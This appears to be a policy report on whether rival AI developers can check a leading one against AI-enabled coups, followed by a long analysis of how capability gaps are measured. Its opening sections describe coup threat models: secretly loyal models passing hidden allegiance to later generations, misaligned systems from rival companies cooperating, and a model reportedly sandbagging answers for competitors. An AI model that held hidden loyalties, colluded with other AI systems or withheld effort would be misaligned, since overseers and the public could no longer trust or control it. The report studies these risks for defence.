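# Whether a trailing AI developer can serve as a credible counterweight to the leader

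## What makes one AI developer a check on another?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems. The leader is the company with the most capable AI at a given time, and any developer behind it is a follower. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. Companies use new models internally for months before they sell them, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, is usually behind the true one. Models differ in who can run them. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer, who can change it, monitor its use or cut off access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and the developer cannot take them back.

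As governments and armed forces hand more of their work to AI, whoever controls the AI could use it to seize a country. One proposed safeguard is to spread critical and military systems over several developers, so that no single company, and nobody who controls one, can act unopposed. Each developer would then be a counterweight to the others, able to stop, expose or replace another, or to deter it from acting. It is much less clear whether a developer could still do this when it trails the leader.

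### Why coups have needed cooperation

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight other soldiers from their own country, so most want to join whichever side will win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts the announcement, the plotters start to gain the support they claimed. A tenth of the army can win this way even when most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers have no safe way of finding out that they are the majority.

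An attempt to seize power can also fail because it depends on other people. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and told the army's special warfare commander, among others, to break down the doors of the National Assembly and drag out the people inside. The police chief ordered a blockade, and some lawmakers had to climb over the wall to get in. The Assembly still passed a resolution demanding an end to martial law. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, which removed Yoon from office in 2025, the Constitutional Court attributed the speed of that vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who performed their duties passively. A criminal court has since sentenced Yoon to life in prison for rebellion, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

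Yoon needed the troops to act, so their foot-dragging was enough to stop him. In Singh's account, passivity helps the plotters, because those who already command a loyal tenth of the army only need the rest to do nothing. Similarly, an AI developer that merely withholds its help will be a check only on people who need that help, not on those who have enough AI of their own.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, sets out how its model Claude should behave, argues that illegitimate grabs for power used to need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. Advanced AI could make those people unnecessary, and there may then be nobody left to resist. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a grab requires and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. But this safeguard is part of the model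 itself and depends on training that Anthropic controls.

Military robots are the extreme case. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current US law to program them simply to follow the president's instructions. Automation would also weaken a slower check that operates after a coup has succeeded. Davidson recalls a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed back power because too much of society would not work with it. A regime with sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate.

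### The argument for several suppliers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of the danger. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, cyber offence, strategic planning and persuasion. It identifies three risk factors that it argues could lead to coups even in established democracies. The first is an AI workforce openly loyal to one person, such as a head of state whose orders the systems put before the law. The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive might direct a company's internal systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that, until compromised systems passed the army's tests and went into service. The third is a few people gaining exclusive access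 to capabilities that nobody else can match.

The gap between developers matters most directly when it gives one of them exclusive access to capabilities. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check, and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. But the number of frontier projects seems likely to shrink. Training costs are rising beyond what most organisations can pay, a company that automates AI research first may pull away from the rest, and governments may merge projects into one for security. Access could also narrow within each company. Executives can demand unrestricted use of the strongest models, and the researchers who now need those models for their work will be gone once AI replaces them.

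A large lead makes most routes to a coup easier. The leader becomes the obvious supplier of AI for designing military systems, and perhaps the only organisation with the expertise to vet that AI. With far better cyber capabilities, it could find vulnerabilities in many weapons at once, and those weapons may well share vulnerabilities if one company's AI designed most of them. It might also build an arsenal in secret, because its AI could do more cognitive labour on military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Forethought therefore rates the risk of a coup as significantly higher when there is only one frontier project. It still sees a risk when several companies are equally capable, because company executives or senior officials could exploit their positions.

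One remedy is to require governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. For autonomous weapons, Forethought calls this "balance of production". Several firms should supply the weapons, so that a firm that subverted its own products would control too few to carry out a coup. This fails if the firms all depend on the same AI. Five drone makers that use one developer's models to design their drones are effectively one supplier. So the AI that designs and pilots the weapons must also come from several developers.

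Developers with similar capabilities could also deploy systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which would limit the harm from any one developer's secretly loyal AI. Forethought adds that this stops being possible if a single project has a large lead. That limit matters because the advice to use several suppliers works best when the suppliers have similar capabilities, and Forethought expects the gap between them to widen.

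### Counterbalancing

Rulers have long applied a similar idea to their armed forces. In the Hamilton College interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin describes counterbalancing as dividing the state's coercive power among multiple, competing organisations. A ruler might keep a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia beside the regular army. These forces report to the regime independently of the military chain of command and have access to the centres of power that a coup must capture. She finds that coups against such rulers succeed less often but are not attempted less often. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) attributed the effect mainly to counterbalancing giving some soldiers an incentive to resist a coup, and less to it making coordination between forces harder.

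Each part of this has a counterpart among AI suppliers. The rival force is a second developer with its own models. A separate chain of command means neither the leader nor anyone who controls the leader can retrain, instruct or switch off those models. Access to the centres of power means the second developer's models already run on the important networks and machines. A rival laboratory whose systems no ministry uses is poorly placed to check the leader, much like a guard regiment stationed far from the capital.

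The analogy with a presidential guard is weaker in two ways. The guard exists to protect the ruler, but the ruler is among the people who might misuse AI, and the ruler's government also signs the contracts with the AI suppliers. In addition, a guardsman with a rifle is roughly a match for a soldier with a rifle, but a trailing developer's AI may not be even roughly a match for the leading developer's.

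### Four things a second developer could do

The easiest way for a trailing developer to check the leader is to replace its systems. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recounts that when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement within hours to provide AI for classified government systems. It attributes this to the top models performing about equally well and overtaking each other in small steps every few months. Moving military software from one model to another presumably takes longer than signing an agreement. Military planners have their own reason to want a substitute at hand. General James Marks argues in a Fortune opinion piece (2026) that no commander would accept a single point of failure in weapons or communications. The drawback is that a government that can easily drop a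 treacherous supplier can just as easily drop one that has refused an improper request.

A second developer could also defend other people against the leader's AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now discover so many vulnerabilities in important software that developers have to use AI to find and patch them in time. Defending against the leader is harder for a follower than replacing it, because a defender has to cope with the best attack the leader's strongest model can devise, even if that model has never been released. A replacement only has to be good enough for a job, such as sorting intelligence reports, whose difficulty does not depend on what the leader can do. Cotra fears a lead so large that the public would have to depend on the leading company's AI for protection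 against that same AI.

To detect misuse, an auditor might use a follower's model to search the leader's systems for secret loyalties, or to read the logs for signs that somebody is planning a coup. Forethought says auditors could fail because their AI is generally weaker than the AI they are examining, or because they don't get enough access to that model's internals and training data. Better access may make up for some of the weakness in the auditor's model, since complete records may reveal problems that even a much stronger model would miss without them. Exposing misuse helps only if the warning reaches people who can still act on it.

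The last possibility is to oppose the leader by force, with drones, robots or cyber weapons that run on a follower's AI. The side with more of these systems might still lose. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of a tenth of the military's AI systems if the other nine tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for people writing safety rules for autonomous weapons, because inaction is the natural default for a cautious system. Forethought's tentative version of a ban on using such weapons at home makes an exception for action against hostile AI systems inside the country. Without such an exception, the uncorrupted majority would not intervene.

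### When the check is credible

To perform any of these tasks, a follower must be capable enough, independent of the leader, and both willing and legally able to act.

The independence of rival AI developers is easy to overstate. They do start with separate owners and interests, whereas security forces outside the army develop organisational interests of their own only over time, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's book. But rivals may still build similar systems. *AI in Government*, an essay on resilience and AI monoculture, warns that leading models often share core design elements, overlapping training data and converging methods, so one subtle flaw could affect supposedly independent systems together. A follower may also depend on the leader's products for its own research. Marks repeats in Fortune an accusation by researchers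 that Anthropic's model Fable 5 gave less useful answers on advanced AI development, a subject on which good answers could help competitors. Planned Obsolescence raises the possibility that severely misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, might cooperate with each other even if rival companies built them.

A developer with excellent technology may still lack the will or legal power to act as a check. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains that companies are poorly placed to police what governments do with their models, because contracts often require them to retain no data and much of the activity is secret. A supplier with a model as good as the leader's could therefore never learn that a customer had used it against the constitution. A private company also has no lawful army, so armed opposition would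 require the follower's systems to be in the hands of a public body that has the authority to use them and does not answer to those plotting against the constitution.

From here on, this report focuses on capability, and considers independence and legal power where they affect how useful a given level of capability is. Capability deserves separate treatment because a follower can lose it without any change in its ownership, contracts or intentions. Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months could mean a much larger difference in ability. The four tasks also need different thresholds. A follower's model might be able to take over the leader's routine government work and still fail to notice an intrusion by the leader's best system, let alone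 repel it. How far ahead does a leader have to be before a follower can no longer replace its systems, and how far before the follower can no longer defend against them, expose their misuse or fight them?

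## How is the distance between two developers measured?

There are three common ways to state how far a follower trails the leader. The score gap is the difference between their scores on a capability scale on a given date. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, usually in months. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which is unknown until it does. All three require a scale that can measure both developers' models, and no single test provides one for long.

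### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score AI models. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get almost everything right and evaluators can no longer use the scores to rank them. Evaluators then move on to harder tests, so two models released a couple of years apart may have few tests in common.

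Educational researchers developed item response theory to solve the same problem in schools, where students sit exams of differing difficulty. The method uses the whole pattern of results to estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts the method to AI, with models in place of students. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, one of the developers the index ranks, funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers worked on it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as independent.

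Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. More capable models should score higher.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 on the index should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but less useful for models far above or below it.

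Shared benchmarks make it possible to place models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same ones. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart they are, and the formula can then estimate how the old model would have scored on the hard one. With dozens of benchmarks and hundreds of models, there are many such overlaps, and a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

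This procedure fixes only the distances between models, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same. Epoch therefore sets two values by hand, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a value of 150 means nothing by itself, but a difference of ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

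The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, uses single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope. The probability that a model solves a task then depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted its general scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and set its units so that, as in chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

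A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, by 10. How much this raises the success rate depends on how hard the task is. If the follower succeeds at a kind of task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the leader's odds are 10 to 1 and it succeeds 91% of the time. On a harder task, where the follower succeeds 10% of the time, the leader succeeds 53% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy task, where the follower succeeds 99% of the time, the leader succeeds 99.9% of the time, a gap of less than one percentage point.

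A gap in ECI points doesn't translate into a fixed difference in performance, because scores rise more steeply with ECI on some benchmarks than on others. Where a follower scores 50%, a leader eight points ahead should score about 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI. On either scale, the odds of solving a task also differ from the odds of beating an opponent, which depend on the contest as well.

### From scores to months

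Epoch AI has used the index to estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then with every model that had ever held the frontier. It then found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured. The headline result of four months is the average lag over all the days.

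Epoch used the bootstrap to decide what counts as "significantly better". It drew a random sample from its full set of benchmark scores, with replacement, so that some scores appeared more than once and others not at all. It then refitted the index from scratch, and repeated the process many times. The variation between the resulting versions of the index shows how much a model's position depends on which results happened to be in the data. Epoch compared the models within each version, because an unusual sample can push many scores up or down together. If the open-weight model beat a past frontier model in at least 5% of the versions, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up with that model.

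This rule is generous to the follower, which can lose in 94% of the versions and still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The generous rule also favors open-weight models with less data available on them, because their scores vary more between versions, which makes it easier for them to win 5% of the versions. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a follower as a counterweight would probably want to count it as level only if it wins in most versions, which would give a lag of at least six months.

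For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on 20 April 2026, and Epoch's table gives it a score of 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model that scores 159.4, so the score gap was 7.8 points. The backward-looking lag runs from the date the frontier first rose above 151.6. That was 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. The highest-scoring earlier model in the table, GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, scores 150.2. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind on the day of its release.

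The strict rule counts Gemini 3 Pro as ahead of Kimi K2.6, but its lead is less than two points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. A looser rule would treat the two models as level if Kimi K2.6 won at least 5% of the bootstrap comparisons between them, and would measure the lag from the release of the next clearly better model. If that model is GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December, the lag falls to 130 days. If Kimi K2.6 also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the next frontier model is GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and the lag falls to 74 days. Frontier models are released weeks or months apart, so a small change in the standard of proof can change the measured lag by weeks or months.

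The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Between a follower's releases, its lag grows by one day each day, then drops suddenly when it releases a better model. No open-weight model with a score in the table overtook Kimi K2.6 before 28 May, by which time the lag under the strict rule had grown to 191 days. Averaging over many days, as Epoch does, avoids picking a flattering or unflattering moment.

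An unchanged model's score can still move, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. In a later version of the table, Kimi K2.6 has 151.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, so the gap between them has grown from just under eight points to almost eleven. The backward-looking lag was more stable in this case. It is still 153 days, because the first frontier model above Kimi K2.6 is still Gemini 3 Pro.

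### Months and capability are different units

Epoch AI's headline figures, an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points, are not equivalent. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. At that rate, the frontier rises less than five points in four months and takes almost seven months to rise eight. The two figures don't match because Epoch resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor when it counts months but uses the best estimates when it counts points. The six-month lag from the strict rule is much more consistent with the eight-point gap.

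The number of points that a month of lag represents also changes over time. Epoch estimates that models without this kind of reasoning gained six points a year, and at that pace eight points would take 16 months. A follower that stays exactly six months behind the frontier trails by seven points if the frontier gains 14 points a year, and by 14 points if AI research speeds up and the frontier gains 28. Somebody who tracked only the lag in months would miss that the gap in points had doubled. This example illustrates Ajeya Cotra's worry about accelerating AI research.

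Points are not a perfect unit of capability either, because a small gap in points may correspond to a large gap in what models can do. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. If that relation still held, a follower seven points behind could handle tasks less than half as long as the leader's, and one 14 points behind, tasks about a seventh as long.

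Backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ because they depend on the speeds of different developers. For a given score gap, roughly:

backward-looking lag = gap / the leader's past speed

forward-looking lag = gap / the follower's future speed

If the leader is seven points ahead and has been gaining 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is six months. If the follower gains only seven points a year, for example because it runs short of chips, it will need twelve months to reach the leader's current level. It will need less than six months if it gains more than 14 points a year.

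Epoch's later table contains examples of both lags. When Gemini 3 Pro set the frontier at 153.1 on 18 November 2025, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, at 146.1. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score 216 days earlier, which is the backward-looking lag. The first open-weight model to exceed Gemini 3 Pro was Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3, so the forward-looking lag was 240 days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counts Kimi K3 among the open models that can do serious coding work.

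The order was reversed for GPT-5.3 Codex, which set the frontier at 156.2 on 5 February 2026. The best open-weight model was then 182 days behind, but Kimi K3 overtook GPT-5.3 Codex only 161 days later. That one strong release closed both gaps, and nobody could have predicted its date from the earlier scores.

The three measures are useful for different purposes. A backward-looking lag gives a rough picture of what the follower can do, because people have already seen what frontier models could do at that earlier date. A forward-looking lag measures how long the leader will keep its present advantage, and so how long it has to use it. If the leader acts today, only today's capability gap matters.

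### Sources of error

Developers can train their models towards public tests, which raises scores more than ability. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and suspects that open-weight developers work harder at improving their public scores. CAISI's results fit this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Converting these scores to odds on CAISI's scale gives a gap of about 60 points on the public test and 280 on the private one.

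Some of that difference may come from the tasks rather than from secrecy, because rewriting a whole tool is a different job from fixing a fault in one. The difference also appears between closed models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six percentage points on the public test and trailed it by 17 on the private one.

Saturated tests cause a different error by making models look closer than they are. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, every model in its main comparison scored 95% or more. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one of them, although Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high on PortBench. Under the logistic formula, if a follower solves 97% of the problems, a leader with ten times the odds solves 99.7%. On a test of 30 problems, such as one of CAISI's three, that difference is less than one correct answer. Epoch tries to limit this error by including only models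 with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Scores depend heavily on how a model is tested. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower, a larger difference than that between the best and worst models on those tests.

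The amount of computing that evaluators allow matters just as much. CAISI capped the text that a model could read and write on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the company's Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. A leader with more chips could use the higher setting more often than a follower with an equally good model.

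For its capability tests, CAISI also used versions of the American models without the outer safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. This approach is right for judging whether a follower could defend against the leader, because a leader that misused its own model could remove those safeguards. It is less suitable for judging whether a follower could replace the leader's product, because ordinary customers get the version with the safeguards on.

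Finally, some models are missing from the data. In May, Epoch had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released four days after Kimi K2.6. That omission turned out to be harmless, because the later table puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, below Kimi K2.6. Outsiders also cannot test the leading developers' unreleased models, which is a more serious omission. Epoch thinks that missing closed models and training towards public tests both tend to make its estimate of the gap too small.

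### When the tests change

The choice of tests can greatly change the measured gap, as happened when Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests in its Intelligence Index in October 2026. The index is a weighted average of test scores, so its points are not comparable with Epoch's or CAISI's. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points under the old version. Using the new version, Artificial Analysis measured a gap of 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best models available to download scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader.

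The new version takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. But almost seven of the 12 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 come from two tests that, going by the weights Artificial Analysis publishes, are not in that 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on these two, which are HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. The detailed scores therefore do not support the simple explanation that public tests had overstated the abilities of open-weight models. The difficulty of the new tests, and the short time developers had to prepare for some of them, may matter as much as secrecy.

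Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on one test in the new index, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. A single number can hide such strengths, and Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its own index despite being very capable in their field. A developer that trails overall could still be a useful counterweight in the one field where it is strong.

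Lags measured in months also depend on the choice of tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between two Anthropic models that were then at most two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In Epoch's later table, the frontier had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months before its release.

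The right test depends on what the follower is supposed to do. If a ministry wants a substitute for routine office work, a public test of similar work may be enough, provided the follower's developers did not train on the answers. Private or newly written tests are a better guide to whether a follower could defend against an attack by the leader, because the leader would look for problems its opponents had never practised on.

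## How close are the leading American developers to one another?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the three American companies competing for first place in the autumn of 2026. When Artificial Analysis switched to the current version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, came sixth with 50.

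That order lasted one day. On 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its score as 65. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it five points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies a score of about 62. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

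The table gives the score of each company's best model after each of these events.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Gap between first and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 | 8 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 | 2 |
| 9 November | 65 | 57 | 60 | 8 |
| 17 November | 65 | 62 | 60 | 5 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 | 4 |

Developers work on a model for months and release it on a single day, so their scores can jump overnight even though their technology improves gradually. Google's score rose by nine points this way on 28 October. The ranking on any given date therefore depends heavily on who released a model most recently. Very small leads mean little because even an existing model's score can change. The scores of Carbon and Opus 5.5 each rose by a point between late October and mid-November.

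OpenAI and Google were only days behind the frontier in November. Fable 5.2 was the first model to score above 60, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon also passed 60 when they came out eight and nine days after it. But Fable 5.2 had raised the top score by five points in a single release, and both companies still trailed it by three or four points.

### How long each lead lasted

Artificial Analysis has changed its tests several times, and Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Comparing the companies' rankings from one date to another is safer than comparing their scores.

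In June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drew level with OpenAI's o3 (Artificial Analysis, *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results*, 2025). In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led Artificial Analysis' benchmark with 50 points, one ahead of Anthropic's best model and two ahead of Google's (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*). Google took a four-point lead in February (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). OpenAI passed Google in April with GPT-5.5, and by 7 June Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was ahead of GPT-5.5 by 61.4 to 60.2 (MEO Advisors, *AA Intelligence Index*, 2026). Two days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put the company almost five points ahead of any other.

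Google's four-point lead therefore lasted about two months, and OpenAI's lead after GPT-5.5 lasted at most six and a half weeks. Anthropic seems to have stayed in front for longer. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked its Fable 5.1 first and the new GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that the two models were level. Between the two reports, GPT-6 Astra's measured improvement over its predecessor rose from four points to six, so the tie may reflect new measurements more than a better model. Anthropic was alone in first place again by 27 October, lost the lead to Carbon the next day and regained it 12 days later.

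From January to November, the top-ranked company changed at least five times. The longest lead lasted about three months, assuming nobody overtook Anthropic between June and September. A customer who had to drop the leading supplier during this period could usually have found another within about five points on the index.

Who leads also depends on the test. Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index at the end of September, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but the new version of the index put Argon seven points behind four weeks later. Epoch AI's index ordered the September models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch's frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so two points are less than two months of progress. On software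 engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

The same was true in November. GPT-6.2 Astra led a test of scientific research tasks and an early test of how well models can plan actions for robots, although Fable 5.2 led overall. On a separate index for coding agents, which write and run software on their own, Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58. A government that bought from all three companies would have the best available system in more fields than one that bought only from the overall leader.

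Fable 5.2 is also slower and more expensive than Neon. At its highest setting, it costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, while Neon costs $6.44 and takes about 21 minutes. A customer could run Neon four times for the price of one Fable 5.2 run. Four attempts by a slightly weaker model may be worth more than one by the stronger model if somebody can easily tell which attempt succeeded. That is often possible with a software repair, which can be tested, but harder with a strategic plan.

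### A wide gap from one release

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra trail Fable 5.2 by only six and eight points, respectively.

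Part of the explanation is that a freelance project succeeds or fails as a whole, so a model whose work usually falls slightly short can gain many successes from a modest improvement. Fable 5.2's odds of success were about 0.70 to 1, roughly 2.6 times the older models' odds of about 0.27 to 1. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, that difference equals about 170 points. GPT-5.5's advantage over the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on CAISI's private PortBench test was larger, at 280 points.

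Anthropic published the comparison before GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon came out, so the 21% figure does not measure what OpenAI or Google could do by the end of the month. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 also did no better than OpenAI's model, and the success rate doubled between one Anthropic flagship and the next. Still, anyone who had to replace Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra on 10 November would have completed about half as many projects successfully, a much larger loss than one would expect from an eight-point gap on an index.

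### Meta, xAI and Amazon

Other American developers are further behind, and their positions change a lot. In the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Elon Musk's company xAI among the top four on its index. By 7 June 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had 53.2 points on MEO Advisors' list, eight fewer than Opus 4.8. The frontier had passed that level on 5 February with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which has 53.6 points on the same list, so xAI was 122 days, or four months, behind.

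Meta was the third-ranked company on 4 September, ahead of xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI. Seven weeks later, every Meta and SpaceXAI model scored 50 or less on the new index, at least eight points behind Opus 5.5. Both companies did better on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with chess-style ratings. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1659 and Grok 4.7 scored 1638, while Carbon, the overall leader at the time, scored 1609. A ministry looking for a second supplier of office software would have had reason to consider either company.

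Amazon released Ergo, an open-weights model, on 1 December. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis builds with item response theory. The figure is second-hand but consistent with the 175 days between the two models' releases.

Amazon's own tests are consistent with a lag of about six months. Amazon (2026) tested several models on tasks from its businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo scored 65.4, between GPT-5.5 at 55.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 80.8. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and GPT-6 Astra in early September, so on this test Ergo was between three and seven months behind OpenAI.

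The average conceals large differences between fields. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Amazon measured 74.2% for Ergo and about 71% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Ergo scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 67.9%. Ergo might replace a leading model in some programming work with little loss, but it would be a poor substitute for one in scientific research.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

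Public rankings leave out models that a company has built but not yet released. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were 1.2 points apart on 7 June and almost five points apart on 9 June. Artificial Analysis had helped Anthropic test Fable 5 before its release, so Anthropic already had the larger lead while the public ranking still showed the smaller one.

The time between a model's first use and its release varies widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on the first day and for paying users over the following days. It also said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so somebody had used it for serious work before the launch. OpenAI waited seven months to release GPT-4, from the end of training in August 2022 to March 2023.

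In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's skill in cyber operations. They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. About two months later Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. This model, Fable 5, uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional guardrails. Even after a release, therefore, a company may have a less restricted version than its customers do, and a test of the public version may underestimate what the company could do in a field that the guardrails cover.

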